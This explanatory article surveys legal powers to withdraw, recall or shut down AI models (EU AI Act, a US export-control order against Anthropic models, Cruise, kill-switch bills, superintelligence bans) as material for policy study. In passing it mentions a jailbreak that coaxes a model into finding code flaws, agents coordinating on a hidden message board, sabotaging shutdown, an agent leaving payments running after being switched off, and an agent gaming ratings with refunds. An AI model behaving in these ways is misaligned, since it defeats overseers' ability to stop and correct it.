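The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The United States has no equivalent law, but its officials have taken AI out of use under laws written for exports, road vehicles and consumer protection. These powers differ greatly in how much evidence an authority needs and how quickly it can act.

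### The EU's steps towards a recall

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents that show whether a developer is obeying the Act. It doesn't need evidence of danger.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** It can do this if the information it received is "insufficient", or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a "concrete identifiable risk".
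3. **Ask for safeguards (Article 93).** The evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.
4. **Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).** The only stated condition is "where necessary and appropriate".

Article 93 doesn't expressly require the Commission to try safeguards before it asks for a recall. But EU measures must be proportionate, so a court would probably ask why a milder measure wouldn't work, much as the American judges did in the asbestos case. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the Commission, and the Commission can make them binding.

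A developer that refuses one of these requests risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can skip this period in an emergency. Ten working days is reasonable for a model that keeps giving bad medical advice, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in less time.

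The Commission first used its power to request information in late August 2026, probably on the 24th. Mondaq gives the 29th, but that was a Saturday, and other accounts give the 24th. Some requests asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. Others, which had little to do with accidents, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

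In September the Commission said publicly that it could have models recalled, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. By early December it had not announced any measure under Article 93, so no court has yet had to decide what "necessary and appropriate" means.

The Commission might have trouble using these powers in response to an accident like the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in that attack was an unreleased prototype. The Commission could still treat the attack as evidence about similar models on the market, and that may be the attack's most practical use.

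Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain uses outright. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, for example, and most systems that read employees' emotions at work. From 2 December 2026 it also bans "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. An authority has to show that a system does the forbidden thing, but not that it has hurt anyone, because lawmakers have already decided that the use itself is harmful. That reasoning is hard to extend to accidents, which usually happen while a system is doing something useful.

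### How the US government took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the US and the company's own foreign employees. Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

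The government acted under export-control law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a consultancy's guide, says the order was a letter under the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence. Anthropic's statement doesn't name the statute, but the department's later letter refers to export licences. The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export law directly against AI models instead of chips.

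The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known weaknesses that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

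The withdrawal lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. These are promises about the company's conduct, whereas the FAA required specific repairs to the 737 MAX before it could fly again.

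In June, officials were worried about misuse, not accidents. Export law would be a poor tool against most accidents because it controls who gets access to a technology, and an agent that deletes a hospital's records does the same harm regardless of its user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied and kept both models running for Americans. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. If companies adopt them, the next such order may not take a model offline for everyone.

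Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### California's suspension of Cruise

California already had a process for ordering driverless cars off the road when it stopped Cruise's robotaxis in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran into her. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

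On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that staff had tried to play all of it over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

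The crash revealed a fault that every car with the same software might have repeated in the same situation, although one crash is very little evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people. The doubts about Cruise's honesty mattered too, because a regulator that relies on a company's accident reports can't judge the danger if it doesn't trust those reports.

The suspension covered only Cruise's driverless permits, so Cruise could still test its cars with a human at the wheel, and Waymo's robotaxis kept running. The DMV set no end date but told Cruise what it had to do to apply for its permits again. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had returned to California.

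The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Most AI developers need no such permission, so an American regulator usually has to find a law they have broken. In December 2023, for example, the Federal Trade Commission used consumer-protection law to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

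### Two proposed shutdown powers

In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill requiring a kill switch, but after the break-ins in the summer of 2026 he asked state agencies how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations came out in November but have not become law either.

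| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The US homeland security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | State officials |
| Trigger | Unintended AI behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or a listed sign of lost control, such as sabotaging a shutdown | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
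| Choice of measure | In proportion to the danger, starting if possible with limits on access, computing power or one capability | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Challenge | The secretary can reconsider, then a federal appeals court can review; a request to reconsider doesn't suspend the order | A court can review the order, which stays in force unless a judge suspends it |

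The federal bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

Some of the bill's triggers are very broad. One is an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer never intended, which could describe both an agent that tries to seize a power station and a customer-service agent that hands out refunds because happy customers give it better ratings. The proportionality requirement would protect the second agent's developer from a shutdown, but perhaps not from a dispute with the department.

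The threshold of 10 deaths doesn't account for how much a system is used. Suppose 200 million people ask a chatbot about their health in a year, and bad advice kills 10 of them. That is one death per 20 million users, and the same chatbot may have persuaded far more people to see a doctor in time. The deaths would be a good reason to investigate, but before ordering a withdrawal, the secretary would also need to know how much people used the chatbot and what they would do without it.

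In other ways the bill is too narrow. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model could escape the law for months. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that, to trigger the emergency power, an incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt the bill, began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the power might not have applied to it. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, so the exclusion makes sense when a test stays inside the laboratory, but much less sense once an agent is inside another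 company's network.

In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

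Under California's proposal, the developer would respond first, and state officials would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Their order would take effect before court review, so a lawsuit would not delay efforts to prevent the harm. The state's emergency office would then investigate each case and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

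The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Read literally, this is a weak condition for putting a model back into service, because switching the model off ends the imminent danger within minutes, even if nobody knows what went wrong. A safer rule would keep the model off until the developer had shown that the same failure was unlikely to happen again.

Critics of emergency powers worry more about orders that last too long. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October, before California's report, the libertarian Cato Institute argued that such powers need an objective trigger and limits on their scope and duration. In its view, neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning that no outsider had checked should be enough. Its example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when Michigan's supreme court struck down a law that had let the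 governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

Shutting down one model is much less intrusive than closing a state's businesses, and California's proposal includes court review. But "a serious risk of losing human control" is harder to establish objectively than ten deaths, and experts could easily disagree about whether it exists. Giving the state a short deadline to convince a judge with fuller evidence would address much of Cato's concern without slowing the first response.

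Others doubt that a kill switch would work. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI systems run in many data centres with backups, so they cannot be shut down from a single point. This is less of a problem when the developer hosts the model and controls who can use it. Anthropic, for example, switched off two models for all its customers on the day it was told to. The greater difficulty is that an abrupt shutdown could cause accidents of its own if a hospital, a bank and an electricity company all rely on the same model. The Kill Switch Act would let officials require developers to move such services to a backup or an earlier version, which would help if someone had already tested the backup.

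California's law could also conflict with federal law. In its original form, a separate bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stronger state protections. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

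### Perez's law of stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a red button is useless without institutions around it. He divides the problem of stopping AI into four dimensions:

- *technical affordances*, or what people can interrupt;
- *interruption authority*, or who may stop what;
- *epistemic triggers*, or what evidence justifies a stop;
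- *epistemic standing*, or whose knowledge counts.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to continue the test that led to the Hugging Face attack shows why the last two matter. The company had the technical means to stop the test, but apparently no rule requiring anyone to stop it once the agents' message board was found.

To test his theory, Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm, following a procedure he had fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop. Where no usable way to stop the system existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four cases out of five, and technical in the rest.

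Perez also examined 39 laws, policies and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could run again.

The survey is easier to trust than the incident figures because anyone can check it by reading the 39 documents. Using two language models to classify the incidents guards against one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. The figures also depend on what the incident reports include. If people stopped the system in 30% of incidents but a third of those reports omitted this, even a classifier that made no errors would find no stop in 80% of incidents, when the true figure was 70%.

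Deciding whether a missing stop was "legal" or "technical" is even harder, because the reader has to imagine what would have prevented the harm. By checking a random sample of 100 incidents, human experts could estimate the share without a stop to within about eight percentage points. The 80% figure also doesn't mean emergency powers would have helped in all those cases. If a hiring program unfairly rejects someone and nobody finds out for a year, the problem is late detection rather than the lack of a way to stop the program.

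Perez warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its work running elsewhere, and this is convincing even without the statistics. Suppose an agent rents a server and sets up an ordinary program there to send payments every hour. If the developer switches off the model, the payments will continue until somebody finds the server.

### Can anyone recall an open-weight model?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer usually cannot switch off other people's copies. California's report acknowledged that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

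A recall order can still be valid if some copies survive, because the AI Act defines a recall as a measure that *aims* to get an AI system returned, taken out of service or disabled. An authority could tell the developer to remove the files, ask hosting sites to do the same, and order businesses to stop using the model. The US Kill Switch Act would be less useful because it applies to companies that offer a system through a service they run, so a developer that only publishes weights would apparently be exempt.

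Surviving copies of a withdrawn model can multiply. When the FDA banned powdered gloves, a forgotten box could hurt only as many patients as there were gloves in it. If people have downloaded a model two million times and 99% of them delete it, 20,000 copies remain, and one person can put the files back online for everyone else. Some users will also have modified the model and renamed it, which makes it harder to find.

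An incomplete recall is more useful against accidents than against deliberate misuse, because a hospital or bank will generally obey the law, at least to avoid being sued, while a criminal has a strong reason to keep a forbidden model. If 95% of use stops, ordinary accidents should also fall by roughly 95%, provided the remaining users aren't much more careless than the rest. Such a recall could be well worth ordering for a model that sometimes deletes its users' files.

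A recall that leaves some copies in use would be much less reassuring if a single accident could be catastrophic. Suppose each copy in use has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an accident that nobody can stop. With a million copies, the chance of at least one such accident is about 63% a year. If a recall leaves 20,000 copies in use, the chance falls to about 2%, which is still twenty times the break-even chance for the accident that kills 10 million people. For such a model, the authority would need its evidence before the developer released the weights. The Commission would be too late if it waited for the first accident before using its power to evaluate the model.

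*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government can reasonably wait a little longer when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because it can still order the developer to switch the model off. A developer could keep that option open for the first six months of an open-weight model by offering it only as a hosted service, then publishing the weights only if no serious fault appeared. But researchers and small companies that want to run the model themselves would have to wait, and six months of hosted use might not reveal what happens when people modify it.

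## What conditions do current proposals for a ban set?

The European Commission can recall a model only after a developer has put it on the market. Four current proposals would prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it: a public statement from October 2025, bills in the US and the UK, and a draft international agreement. None requires an accident first, because their supporters think people might not survive one involving superintelligence. The proposals differ in what else they would stop and in what would end the ban.

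### A ban until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the statement, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

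The Statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence of widespread concern. If "broad consensus" means that fewer than 5% of researchers still give a chance that high, the ban could last a very long time. A simple majority would be much easier to reach, since most of those surveyed already gave a lower chance, but few people would consider a 9% chance of extinction safe.

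Public support is a separate condition for lifting the ban, so voters could keep it in place even after scientists were satisfied. The Institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as support for this result.

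### The US and UK bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in early September 2026, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

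The moratorium would therefore end when officials finished writing the rules, even if no one had learned to control the systems. Each advanced system would then need federal approval, so the level of protection would depend largely on how strict the rules were.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. In early September, MeriTalk reported that the term covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, it covered AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A model as good as an average translator, accountant and programmer might have met the earlier definition but would probably not meet the later one.

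The libertarian magazine Reason found a bigger problem in the bill's text, which also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But the sponsors said in their press release that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would make it illegal to develop, fund, deploy or possess some of today's leading models. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

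The sponsors could point out that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model after changing it. Removing AI research capabilities would be difficult, because much of what makes a model useful to an AI researcher also makes it useful to other programmers. A better definition might set a measurable limit, such as a limit on the share of a standard set of research projects that a system can complete without help.

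*Reason* also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive, because regulators refuse to approve unproven drugs on the same grounds.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. It had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. After the midterm elections, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He thought some Republicans might support such a bill. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

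The UK bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state. Under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the term covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can evade, displace or disable human authorities. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI's intelligence compares with a person's, so an AI that could take over the army's communications would count even if it did other tasks badly. A much simpler program that could shut down police computers for a week might also count. The UK bill is milder than the American one on precursors to superintelligence, because the government would monitor and restrict them but not necessarily ban them.

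*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but that the government called it the wrong approach. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to make much progress beyond its second reading, listed for 13 November.

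### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement that the US and China would lead and other countries would join. It limits the computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations:

- nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations;
- training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires approval and monitoring;
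- anyone may train a model with less than 10²².

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

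Inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is doing, so the agreement would have them track the chips:

1. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, into a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the few factories that make them.
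4. At the monitored sites, inspectors check whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

The limit on unmonitored chips still leaves room for cheating. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. Someone who hid 160 chips would reach the upper limit in ten weeks.

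Better training methods would make this more dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that would take 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the upper limit in about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate.

The draft agreement therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the rules harder to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Barnett thinks a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed, because so few people can advance the state of the art. But a method can be short enough to send in an email, and monitoring researchers would achieve much less if AI could do the research by itself.

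Critics can reasonably doubt that countries would let rivals inspect their military data centres. Inspections could still be useful even if they missed some cheating. If a forbidden project takes three years and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it each year, it has a 12.5% chance of escaping detection. If better methods cut the project to one year, its chance of escaping detection rises to 50%.

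The agreement would also need a response to cheating. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the prohibited work. A physical attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could cause the kind of escalation a ban is meant to prevent, so the threat of one would be more credible against weaker countries.

### The cost of waiting for decades

Any long ban would delay benefits as well as dangers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the US lead, hurt AI companies and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure many experts find plausible, justifies accepting these drawbacks.

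Jones supposes that AI could prevent about 40 million deaths a year, which allows a rough test of this. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. A delay that removed this risk completely could therefore last up to 20 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented. If the delay only reduced the risk from 10% to 5%, the limit would be 10 years. Removing a 1% risk would justify a delay of up to two years.

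These figures favor the case against a ban in some ways. They are based on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring the full medical benefit immediately and that existing AI would bring none of it, and they leave out future generations. But a ban has to do more than postpone the danger. If developers resumed work in 2046 without knowing any better how to control superintelligence, people would have lost twenty years of possible benefits and would still face the same risk.

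### When would developers stop by themselves?

AI companies have set their own conditions for stopping, but have changed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race has the most reason to neglect safety, so under the new condition it can keep going when a pause might matter most. Anthropic might reply that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take its place.

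In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Miotti objected that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because researchers might use the extra time to find better methods of control. But a slower pace sets no point at which development would stop if they don't find any.

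Anthropic's November delay makes its next training run conditional on safety progress that satisfies Amodei. Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence outstrips people. This could mean a lasting cap on capability, but someone would have to work out how to measure the gap.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Trigger | Return condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | No event needed | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
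| US bill: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | No event needed | None |
| US bill: pause | Advanced AI development | No event needed | New department, safety rules and a review process |
| UK bill | Superintelligence, with limits on precursors | No event needed | None reported |
| Draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | No event needed | Superintelligence can be developed safely |
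| Anthropic's policy since February | Anthropic's development | Inadequate safeguards and a significant lead | Anthropic's judgment |
| Anthropic's November delay | Training of its next model | Anthropic's decision | At least six weeks, and Amodei satisfied with progress |

In September, Sanders's office accused AI companies of taking no "meaningful steps" toward keeping their promises to pause, according to MeriTalk. That charge now looks overstated, because OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks and both companies later delayed models. But a company that sets its own condition for resuming work also decides whether it has met that condition, and it does so under pressure from competitors and investors.

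### The timing problem

It would be risky for governments to wait for better evidence before choosing among these proposals, for a reason the British academic David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people may depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. Regulators faced this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, with asbestos.

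Barnett applies a similar argument to AI and asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain it. He lists 15 ways this could happen. In his judgment, four are reversible, such as countries refusing inspections, because they could later change their minds. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse:

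- researchers keep finding more efficient training methods;
- a new kind of AI needs far less computing;
- a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model;
- a developer releases such a model;
- an AI model that can act autonomously is released.

All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy but can't reliably destroy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. If a country deleted a dangerous model, its rivals could never be sure that it hadn't kept a copy. The US bill's plan to supervise the destruction of superintelligence would face the same problem. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to contain it afterwards.

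His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help people develop a more dangerous one. He assumes that existing models don't meet this definition, so his plan would leave them in use. That assumption became less secure in November, when METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, according to Reason. If existing models already meet the definition, monitoring new training runs would not be enough.

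How long governments should wait depends on how likely they are to lose control in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and that the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as wrongly banning safe AI. Two years of research would settle the question, but there is a chance *r* that by then nobody could enforce a ban. If we count the loss from a wrongful ban as 1, the expected losses are

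ban now: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

wait two years: 0.1 × *r* × 100 = 10*r*.

Waiting is better only if *r* is below 9%. If *r* is 30%, a government should ban advanced AI now, unless it can reduce *r*. If it could reduce *r* to 5% by tracking chips, it would be better to do that and wait. This example assumes that a ban imposed today would be permanent and that the research would give a clear answer, so a real decision would be harder.

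Barnett similarly recommends that governments take fairly cheap measures now to keep the option of a ban. He helped draft the international agreement, so he is likely to be sympathetic to a ban. But the case for keeping the option open holds even for people who don't believe a ban is necessary, provided the measures stay cheap and governments don't treat chip records as a substitute for finding out whether the systems are dangerous.

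### Would a country stop if its rival might continue?

The most common objection to a moratorium is that rivals would keep developing AI. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

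This objection is fairly strong against the US bill, because its pause would begin immediately, before any international agreement. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but negotiations could easily take longer. A joint moratorium would avoid this problem if both countries wanted to keep the moratorium in place.

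Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to ask when they would. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A paused state can still win later. The payoffs for each state are:

- 1 if it wins safely;
- 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1;
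- −*C* if there is a catastrophe, which hurts both states.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe from racing is 15%. The model also includes the size of the leader's capability advantage and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

Here is a simplified version with two equally capable states and *W* at 1, so the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, suppose it has a 90% chance of winning. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced. Each state's expected payoff is then:

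| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| **Race** | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If its rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to 76.5%, but creates a 13.5% chance of catastrophe. Pausing is therefore better for it if

0.135*C* > 0.265,

or if *C* is more than about 2. The state doesn't have to care about anyone else. It only has to think that a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad for itself as winning would be good.

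If the rival races, pausing is much less attractive. It cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, but it reduces the chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 10%. Pausing is then better only if *C* is more than about 22.

These two thresholds produce three of the four situations Roussel and colleagues identify. When *C* is below 2, both states race (*Preemption*). When it is above 22, both pause whatever the other does (*Safe Harmony*). When it is between the two, each state does what it expects the other to do (*Trust*). Inspections would help most here, because they give each state a reason to believe the other has paused. In the remaining situation, *Subversion*, a leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while a weaker one races because this is its best chance to overtake.

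The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If racing has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15%, *C* has to be about 8 before a state will join a rival's pause. At 15%, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1 if the loser keeps some of the benefits and *W* is 0.7, so sharing the medicines and wealth that superintelligence might produce could make a moratorium easier to agree on. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% partly on surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors also work for the Future of Life Institute.

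In the model, racing isn't always in a state's own interest. Whether it is for the US and China depends on what their leaders believe, which the model doesn't establish. A leader who thinks losing to a rival would be as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero and will always race. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly worry about losing control of AI, but several of their examples date from 2023 and concern researchers or the public rather than heads of government.

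In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was also proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant the systems that the bills would ban. If he did, his statement suggests that he sees little danger in racing to build them and that better inspections wouldn't change his mind.
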